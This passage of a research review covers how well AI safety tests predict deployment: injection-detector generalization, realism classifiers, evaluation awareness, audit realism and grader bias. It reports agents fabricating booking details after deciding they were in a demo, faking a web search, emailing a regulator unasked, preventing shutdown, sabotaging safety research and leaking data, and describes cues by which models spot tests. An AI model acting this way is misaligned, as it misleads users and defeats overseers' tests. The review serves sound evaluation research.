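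The averages hide large differences between datasets and between models. The Llama probe's accuracy on the jayavibhav dataset was 94.5% when training included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it did not. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. On deepset, it fell from 80.2% to 77.7%, so that dataset is hard either way. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

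Part of the gap may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin combined the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives consistently lower scores than the rest, the pooled AUC falls even if that probe ranks its own prompts correctly. The probes do seem to have scored on different scales, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A deployed detector with a fixed threshold would have the same problem. A developer could fix it by resetting the threshold, but that would not help a detector that cannot tell attacks from harmless prompts.

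### Datasets with only one label

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A probe can learn that text laid out like a corporate email is harmless, because every prompt from the Enron email collection is. This raises its cross-validation score, so the gap might just come from badly chosen datasets.

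Fomin checked whether the problem persists when a dataset's identity does not determine the label by restricting the comparison to datasets with both labels. The average gap was then 41.1 points, but much of it came from BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. The problem persisted without BIPIA, with an average gap of 12.5 points on the remaining five datasets and a range of 3.4 to 22.2. These figures appear to be for accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the AUC gap of 8.4 points.

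Duplicates do not explain the gap either. About 10.5% of the material, all harmless prompts, had exact copies in another dataset. These copies stay in the training data when one dataset is left out, so they probably inflated the leave-one-dataset-out results slightly.

### Leaving out a whole type of attack

Fomin also left out entire categories. For example, a probe tested on harmful requests was trained on neither of the two datasets that contain them. This lowered pooled AUC by 2.8 points more than leaving out one dataset did. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy on jailbreaks and planted instructions fell by a point or less.

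For those two types of attack, training on other datasets of the same type hardly helped. It did help with harmful requests, because the two datasets are similar and training the probe on either one prepared it for the other. Leaving out a category is a much stricter test than withholding a branch of one generator's taxonomy, because the source of the data changes along with the risk.

### What the probes had learned

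A classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activity as many features, each ideally tied to one concept.

To find shortcuts among these features, Fomin compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, w, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, w₍₋ᵢ₎. Retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

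r = minᵢ (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w).

A feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning it loses more than half its weight when one particular dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts separated attacks from harmless prompts only weakly. The other six separated them well in the full collection, so simply checking which features correlate with attacks would not have exposed them as shortcuts. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

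But removing all 14 shortcuts hardly changed the results, because other features could take their place, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training a network so that its features would not reveal the source. The remedies changed leave-one-dataset-out results by −1.75 to +0.7 points, in line with DomainBed's results on images. The worst remedy was deleting the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks, so removing it damages attack detection.

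As with the image and language results, the size of the gap does not carry over to agents, but the method does. It needs one training run per dataset, which takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for an agent. Fomin notes that if the datasets were made in similar ways, leaving one out will understate the performance drop in deployment.

### Misses made with confidence

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that three published detectors did not become less certain when they met unfamiliar attacks. Such a drop in certainty would make these attacks less of a problem, because a system could send doubtful cases to a person. For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of direct attacks, then used the same threshold for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in emails and tables.

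The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, and they missed far more attacks of some kinds than of others. Biswas measured the detectors' confidence in their misses with severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. A very low threshold would guarantee a high severity, since a missed attack must score below it, but either way the scores could not be used to spot the difference in miss rates.

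A standard calibration check can fail to reveal this. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often attacks occur, and the usual calibration error averages over attacks and harmless inputs together. For Meta's Prompt Guard 2, on scams and misinformation planted in documents, that error was a low 0.062, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even giving every attack a probability of zero would have added at most 60/838, or about 0.072, to the combined error.

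The detectors missed most of the planted instructions that worked when Biswas ran them on two Qwen models. The study does not isolate the effect of training data, though, because Biswas used the detectors as published. The attacks differed from the data used to set the threshold, but they may not have differed from the data used to train the detectors.

### Many generators instead of one

If all the scenarios from one generator share certain patterns, a developer might reduce their influence by using many generators. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that training on synthetic data makes a model's output less varied, and that drawing the data from more source models can reduce this effect. This supports using several generators, but it does not show that safety training will generalize better.

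*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, takes the idea furthest. Its guard models judge single user requests and agent responses. To train them, the team gave 74 open models the definitions of 185 risks and asked each to write pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording. After filtering and translation, the training data contained about 935,000 user requests and 274,000 responses in 133 languages.

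The team built its own tests with the same pipeline as the training data, but used new prompt templates and scenario descriptions and removed near-copies of training items. Seven models, including the two that had checked the training data, voted on the labels. In describing the tests, the team does not mention withholding any of the 74 generators, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the guards depend on the style of the models that wrote the training data.

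The team also built a test from five public benchmarks. Other people produced the original material, but the team kept only examples that matched its own taxonomy and labelled them with the same seven models, so the test is not fully independent of the training data, although the team calls it that. The largest guard's F1 fell from 96.95 on the team's own requests to 91.29 on this test.

The modest fall in F1 understates how many more harmless requests the guard wrongly flagged on the outside test. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of them on its own test and 33% on the outside one. F1 fell so little partly because two thirds of the outside examples are risky. Flagging everything would score about 81 there, compared with 63 on the team's own test.

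Fit to the 74 generators is one possible explanation. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 went from about 2% false alarms to 51% by the same calculation, so the outside test's harmless examples are probably harder, or its labels more debatable. A crossed design could separate these explanations, but the team would need enough data from the outside sources to train a second guard.

With 74 generators, the team could easily test whether a guard depends on the generators' writing style. It could group the models into families, train a guard on all but one family, test it on the family left out, and repeat for each family. A comparison guard trained on the same amount of data from all the families would show whether the omitted family's examples were just harder. Agent-safety researchers do not seem to have tried this with a large set of generators. Even a good result would not show that the guard generalizes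 to other prompts or taxonomies, because all 74 models worked from the same instructions, much as MultiNLI's 380 writers did.

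## Can a classifier measure how far generated scenarios are from real ones?

The splits in the last section all need test scenarios with reliable verdicts. A developer who has some real trajectories without verdicts can still measure how far they are from generated ones by checking how well a classifier tells the two apart. A large distance doesn't mean the agent will behave worse in real use.

### The test, step by step

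Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated trajectories and 1,000 real ones.

1. Label the generated trajectories 0 and the real ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

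If the generated and real scenarios come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. A classifier's accuracy on n test items then varies around ½ with a variance of 1/(4n). With 1,000 test items, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Trajectories from the same user or the same seed scenario should go in the same half of the train/test split, or the classifier can score well by memorizing them.

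Let e be the classifier's error rate. A common way to turn it into a distance is the proxy A-distance,

d = 2(1 − 2e),

which is 0 when the classifier guesses and 2 when it is always right. With an error of 5%, d = 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8.

The same error rate gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, which caps the gap between the agent's failure rates on the two sources. Let A be the set of trajectories that the classifier calls generated, and let G(A) and D(A) be the probabilities of that set under the generator and in real use. With equal numbers of each kind,

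accuracy = ½ G(A) + ½ [1 − D(A)],

so G(A) − D(A) = 1 − 2e = 0.9. Total variation can't be smaller than this difference, so it is at least 0.9, or about 0.87 after allowing for sampling error. A better classifier might find a larger difference.

### Distance and danger

A total variation of 0.9 makes the cap too high to be useful, but the actual gap could still be zero. The classifier may have reached 95% accuracy by using formatting that the agent ignores, such as timestamps and cut-off lines in real logs.

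The opposite case, in which a classifier barely detects a difference that matters, is worse. Suppose the generator matches real use except that it never produces 2% of real situations. Even the best classifier would be right only 51% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, a classifier test with 1,000 items would detect the difference about 16% of the time. Yet an agent that fails in 2% of the generated scenarios and in all of the missing situations would fail in about 4% of real cases, twice its failure rate on the generated scenarios.

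### Getting more out of the classifier

One remedy is to put both samples into the same format, match their lengths, and train the classifier again. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, the proxy A-distance falls from 1.8 to 0.8, and most of the original distance came from differences in format and length.

A classifier can separate test prompts from real ones almost entirely by their format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe on a language model's internal activity to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of similar length. A second model then rewrote real chat requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests, but none of the free-form test prompts. A probe trained on both formats in both classes mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly labelled every free-form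 test prompt. But its test items came from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognize the sources.

Rewriting can also leave its own traces. Some of Devbunova's rewrites at first contained leftover answers, and removing them raised the share labelled as tests by at least 24 percentage points. A developer should run both samples through the same rewriting program, even the one that already looks right.

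A developer can also check which features the classifier relies on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading the examples it is most confident about and checking which features carry the most weight. When the classifier is a language model, its reasoning gives some clues. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked a model to pick out one simulated conversation from many real ones, and in its reasoning the model noted that the simulated one was much longer. Plenty of tests are short, so they suspected that the model was just finding the odd one out rather than recognizing a test.

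The most informative check is whether the agent's failure rate changes with the classifier's realism score. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 generated scenarios by that score and divides them into fifths. If the agent fails in 4 of the 200 most artificial-looking scenarios and 18 of the 200 most realistic-looking ones, its overall failure rate is probably too low. If the rate is about the same in every fifth, the differences the classifier detects may not matter to the agent. The realistic-looking scenarios might just be harder, so the developer should run the untrained base model on them too. The classifier should be given only the request, the tools and the starting environment, because the agent's actions could reveal whether it failed.

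The classifier's scores can also be used to weight the generated scenarios. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that a classifier's odds are proportional to the likelihood ratio between the two samples. If the samples are the same size and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a scenario an 80% chance of being real, that scenario is four times as common in real use as in the generator's output, so it should count four times in the average. Weighting becomes unreliable when the classifier is very accurate, because a few scenarios then get most of the weight. It also can't account for situations that the generator never produces.

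### When the tested model is the classifier

A classifier may find differences between generated and real scenarios that don't affect the agent. Differences that the agent itself detects are harder to dismiss, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. This evaluation awareness could be one reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*. Devbunova puts the human AUC at about 0.92.

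Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts. Across 12 models, AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed-model family scored highest. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones because both the transcripts and the questions changed. They may also be somewhat inflated, because only 24% of the test transcripts were agentic, compared with 44% of the real ones, so a model could score higher by treating any agentic transcript as real.

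These measurements also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real transcripts written by all six. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have accounted for none, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A study that compares tests written by one model with real transcripts written by another therefore partly measures which model's style looks more real.

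Bigger models seem to use subtler cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that over 90% of the reasons models under 5 billion parameters gave for their verdicts concerned formatting or artificial-looking inputs. For models of around 12 billion, that share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved the purpose of the prompt or memory of known benchmarks. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if the trend holds, cleaning up the format will do less to disguise a test as models get bigger.

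A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as a result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a June 2026 report by Baek, Noh and colleagues from the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, tested three agents on 12 office and personal tasks in realistic environments. The agents rarely showed explicit awareness of the simulation, and did so in only one scenario, which involved booking flights through a browser. In one run, the booking site would not open, and the agent decided that it was in a demo, made up reservation details and set out to add the flights to the user's calendar. In real use, the same response to a broken website would leave the user without a flight.

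So evaluation awareness can make a test score too high or too low. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends keeping the tests but narrowing the claims about deployment that evaluators base on them.

### Realism scores in automated audits

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios live. An auditor model plays the user and invents the tool outputs, while the tested model responds. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to counter evaluation awareness, including a filter that scores the realism of each action the auditor proposes and triggers a revision if the score is too low.

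Researchers now often score whole audits by realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit with a real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. Comparing two transcripts is easier than judging one alone, so the win rate shouldn't be used in the formula for the proxy A-distance.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues instead had the auditor draft several versions of each action. A copy of the tested model then criticized the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use.

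| Study | Tested model | Realism win rate | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% → 32.8% | No significant change |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | Rose |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | Rose |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | Fell |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | Rose |

Even after these improvements, the judges usually spotted the audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues' gains may also be slightly inflated, because copies of the tested model both chose the drafts and judged the finished audits. But the tested models also voiced less suspicion during the audits, according to scores from two other models.

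The scenarios themselves changed as they became more realistic, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of fooling the model. The more realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less blatant. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and no human was within reach. The realistic audits never included that situation. GPT-5.5's audits also drifted furthest from their instructions. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused blatant requests but went along with harm buried in routine work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving a Petri auditor an outside codebase sometimes reduced the misbehaviour the auditor brought out, so more realistic materials don't reliably make an audit more revealing.

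Some scenarios look like tests no matter how good the simulation is. Kissane and colleagues tried one in which an agent can prevent its own shutdown. With real materials alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to only 19.3%.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two causes. They took coding tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in an improved version of Petri. Asked which of two transcripts was the test, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time. When the same simulator ran tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could again pick out the tests. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, since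 the same task would look just as suspicious in deployment. Kissane and colleagues have some evidence for that, because their judge often mistook real but harmful chats for tests. But the argument only works if the task would be equally rare and strange in deployment, and an agent that sees sabotage opportunities every day may stop suspecting them.

Another approach is to extend real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's login fails while a colleague's working credentials sit in a nearby file. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch. The first two figures were bound to be close because the judge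 read the real opening along with the continuation, and they rest on only ten sessions. Separately, the models' own remarks showed possible suspicion in 5 of 900 audits, about the same low rate as in the unaltered sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 noticed that an identifier the auditor had invented looked fake.

Audits built from scratch had a win rate of 29% here and 4.6% in Kissane and colleagues' study. Win rates depend heavily on the judge, the scenarios and the real transcripts used for comparison, so they are useful for comparing methods within a study but not across studies.

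### Tests built from production conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes every situation from real users. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses it in its safety reviews before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

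GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each set of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

By that measure the simulation is nearly perfect, but a simulation that looks real to a model can still give a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of 20. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and checked the predictions after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, they usually got the direction right, but across all 20 kinds they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Their worst miss was a habit of using the browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies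 and found 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated environment didn't work quite like the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model invent the tool outputs. When a judge compared the simulated continuation with the real one, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. They had tuned the simulator's prompt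 against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge, so a new judge might be better at telling them apart.

### What privacy leaves out

The most realistic trajectories are also the most private, and privacy rules keep some kinds of use out of the data entirely. For the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software, and technical limits excluded conversations with attached files. An agent that handles a company's payroll would do most of its work in the excluded categories.

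Outside researchers can't get even the filtered data, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so it's a usable substitute for chat. They did not test a public substitute for agents. Lim and Neo's coding sessions are one candidate, but people who publish their sessions may work differently from people who can't. Ahlqvist and colleagues used donated coding sessions as one of their comparison sets but could not release them, so others can't repeat that part exactly.

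Some teams publish rewritten cases instead. For *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 60 trajectories from patterns they had seen in safety audits of office agents. They removed or changed anything that could identify a person, an organization or a system, and released none of the original logs. The failures are real, but the wording, file names and clutter are no longer the original ones. A classifier could measure how much the rewriting changed, but only someone with access to the logs could train it.

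## What changes when the grader or simulator is also the generator?

A test built from independent or real scenarios can still overlap with the training pipeline through the models used to run and score it. Developers usually have language models grade the runs, and often have them simulate the user or the tool outputs too. If the model that wrote the training responses also does any of these jobs, it can inflate the score of an agent trained on those responses. GPT-4o did several of these jobs in Zhou and colleagues' AutoSafe.

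When the generator is also the grader, it may favour the style the agent learned from it. An agent might write a careful note about checking the payroll file and then delete the file anyway, and a grader that writes the same kind of note may still pass the agent. When the generator is also the simulator, it may return the same tidy tool outputs and patient user replies that the agent saw in training. When it is also the filter, it may remove the cases it classifies as ambiguous from both the training pool and the test.

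### How a biased grader creates a safety gain

Suppose an agent is safe in 70% of 1,000 independent test scenarios both before and after training. On the developer's test, which uses the same scenario generator as the training, its true score rises from 60% to 80%. The grader scores the untrained agent correctly but scores the trained agent 5 points too high.

| | Same-generator, true | Same-generator, graded | Independent, true | Independent, graded |
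|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Trained agent | 80% | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| Safety gain | 20 points | 25 points | 0 points | 5 points |

The independent test now shows a 5-point gain that doesn't exist. The gain would look statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), and adding scenarios would only make it look more certain. Comparing the two tests doesn't expose the error, because both gains contain the same bias. Optimism, the difference between the two gains, is 20 points whether it is calculated from the true scores or the graded ones. If the grader were equally lenient with both versions of the agent, the scores would be too high but the gains would be right.

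### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two chat benchmarks.

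Let W(i, j) be student i's win rate according to judge j, and A(i) the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score for a pair of students is

½ [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)].

The score was 23.6% for two Mistral-7B students, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini. If the students were equally good, each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins, and the other judge gave that student about 38%.

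The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker.

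For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, but those two judges could still be biased. The score only compares one judge with the other, so if both rated the same style highly, both could favour both students over a model trained on something else, and the score could still be near zero.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of responses without writing any. Safety training that has an agent imitate generated safe actions is closer to the 23.6% case.

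These are judgments of chat quality, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Leakage is therefore more likely when a grader judges whether an agent should have asked before deleting a file, which is more a matter of opinion, than when it checks whether the agent deleted the file.

### Later studies of judges

Judges can also favour answers from their own model family when no training is involved. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge each other's answers, using a larger and a smaller model from each family so that no model judged its own text. Judges from the same family gave an answer 6.7 points more support on average than judges from other families, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across families. A 5-point bias is therefore realistic, at least for comparisons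 between chat answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured this bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The more obvious test, whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families' answers, is misleading because it makes the judge from the family with the best answers look the most biased.

The closest case to safety grading is *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots. Three judges each scored all three families of chatbots, and one judge scored its own family 0.99 higher on a graded scale. Averaging several judges' scores would not fix this, because the lenient judge's scores would still raise the average.

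Not every study finds a bias. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude and had five models judge the results. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But a modest bias towards the data source could have gone unnoticed, because the test had only 200 scenarios and the criterion required a clear effect in both trained models.

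### Models ranked by their own benchmarks

A model that writes a benchmark has an advantage on it even when another program does the grading. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training data, translate the texts into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first of the three on its own benchmark. When an unrelated program graded the translations, each model's average rank was 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

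In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause using mathematics and general knowledge questions. Seven models scored higher relative to the others on benchmarks they had written. The gain was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge, on a scale where the average model's score is 1. Wording and choice of topic explained little of this. Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge, because a model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test.

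Neither team trained a new model on the benchmark generator's data, but an agent trained that way could inherit the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator wrongly treats it as safe to email a payroll file to anyone who claims to work in Finance. Its training responses will teach the agent to send the file, and as a grader it will mark the action safe. This error doesn't depend on style, so rewriting the agent's messages before grading would not remove it.

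The nearest evidence on filters also comes from Xu and colleagues. When a model wrote each text together with its translation, it seemed to avoid texts it could not translate well. The error score for Gemini's translations from Bemba was 8.49 when it wrote only the texts and 2.73 when it wrote both, though errors fell much less for GPT-4.1 and Claude. A model that writes scenarios together with their safe responses, or one that filters scenarios, could avoid difficult cases in the same way. To find out how much this matters, a developer can keep a sample of the rejected scenarios, have people label them, and score the agent on those too.

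### Traces of the generating model

Generated data can influence a model in ways that inspection doesn't reveal. For *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (July 2026), May Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents at work. In some, the agent shut down or slowed other programs to finish its own task. Dixit then had Gemini remove the harmful steps, and separately had Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write harmless records from scratch. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information after training on each set.

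| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| With harmful steps, by Gemini | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Records that were harmless from the start did less damage than the filtered ones. Dixit concludes that the tendency is spread through the whole record, perhaps in the wording or the order of the tool calls. Alternatively, Gemini may not have removed everything it should have. The reported check for leftover signs of bad intent covers tool names.

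The difference between Gemini's and Claude's harmless records is more directly relevant to shared generators, because both models had the same tasks and instructions. It is also less certain, because the confidence intervals nearly overlap and the test used a single prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote some of the training data and graded these runs, so it might have favoured the model trained on its own records. Dixit found a similar difference when Gemini did the grading, which makes that explanation unlikely.

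### Agents that learn their simulator

*LOGIGEN* (2026) includes an experiment in which a shared simulator hid a problem, even though a program, not a language model, graded the training by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at a setting that made its replies predictable. They tested the agent on τ²-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The agent's score stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. An agent trained with more varied DeepSeek replies did not show this decline.

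In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a chat assistant with a language model playing the user. The assistant's rewards rose, but when 283 people compared it with the untrained version, it won 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of the time.

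Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. This could make an agent that has learned to pause and ask look safer than it is. A simulated office manager explains which files matter, while a real one may reply "just do it" and leave the agent to decide about the payroll file.

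Simulated tools raise the same concern, since developers can now train agents entirely on tool outputs that a language model generates, as in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025). The same model can also both run a simulation and judge its realism. Williams and colleagues found that a judge could barely tell their simulated coding sessions from real ones, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that a different model would notice.

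Simulators can also make agents look worse than they are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that people confirmed only 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu's simulated tools as real-world risks.

### Changing the grader and the simulator

The easiest check is to regrade the same runs, including the untrained agent's, with a model from another family. If the two graders agree about the untrained agent but not about the trained one, at least one probably has a bias that affects the measured safety gain. If they agree about both, they may still share a bias, as GPT-4o and Llama might.

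Developers can change the simulator in the same way. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents with nine simulated users that were not used in the agents' training, and the improvement held with all nine. Suh and colleagues found that switching simulators exposed the same weakness as their study with real people, at much lower cost. Scores for a simulator's general quality are less useful here. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three published scoring methods on a simulator that gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback. None detected the favouritism, though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

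Running real tools in a sandbox avoids the tool simulator altogether. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) does this for 356 tasks.

### Checking the system's state

A program can check many outcomes without reading anything the agent wrote, so the agent's style can't influence the result. In *LOGIGEN*, the program counts the database rows that differ from the correct final state, ignoring details such as timestamps. For the payroll scenario, a program could check whether the workbook still exists with the same contents and whether the agent changed anyone's access to it.

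Such checks catch only the harms that someone thought to specify. They would miss a misleading summary, and they can't detect whether the user approved a deletion unless the system records approvals.

Giving an LLM grader access to the system is not an equivalent check, because text in the prompt can still change its verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader inspected a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, and scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert, the score fell to 0.70 and the grader marked the run as failed.

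### Human grading of a sample

For everything else, people can grade a random sample of runs without knowing which agent produced them or what the grader decided. In the example at the start of this section, suppose they grade 400 runs from each version of the agent. They would find about 20 unsafe runs that the grader had passed among the trained agent's runs, and none among the untrained agent's. The estimated bias would be 5 points, with a 95% margin of about 2 points. A real grader also fails some safe runs and makes mistakes on the untrained agent's runs, which would widen the margin.

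The team should also report how often the people agree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two NLP researchers agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons (Cohen's kappa 0.48). With that much disagreement, a 5-point bias would be hard to establish, and the team may need clearer rules about what counts as safe before it grades more runs.

DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a grader if it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. A team measuring a safety gain should calculate this agreement separately for the trained and untrained agents. Suppose a grader matches experts on 95% of the untrained agent's runs and 85% of the trained agent's. With equal numbers of runs, its average agreement would be 90%, which could look acceptable. But if all its mistakes were passing unsafe runs, it would overstate the gain by 10 points.

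## When does a same-generator score still say something about deployment?

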